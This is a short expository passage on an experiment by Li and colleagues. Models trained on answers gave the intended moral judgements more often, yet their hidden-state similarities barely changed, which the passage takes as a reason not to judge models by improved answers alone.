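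The experiment by Li and colleagues shows how behaviour can mislead. The models they trained on answers soon improved, giving the intended moral judgement about 69% to 78% of the time. But the similarities among their hidden states hardly changed, which suggested that the training had not reorganised how the models represented moral categories. The similarities did not indicate that these models would become easier to manipulate, but they were a good reason not to judge the models by their improved answers alone.
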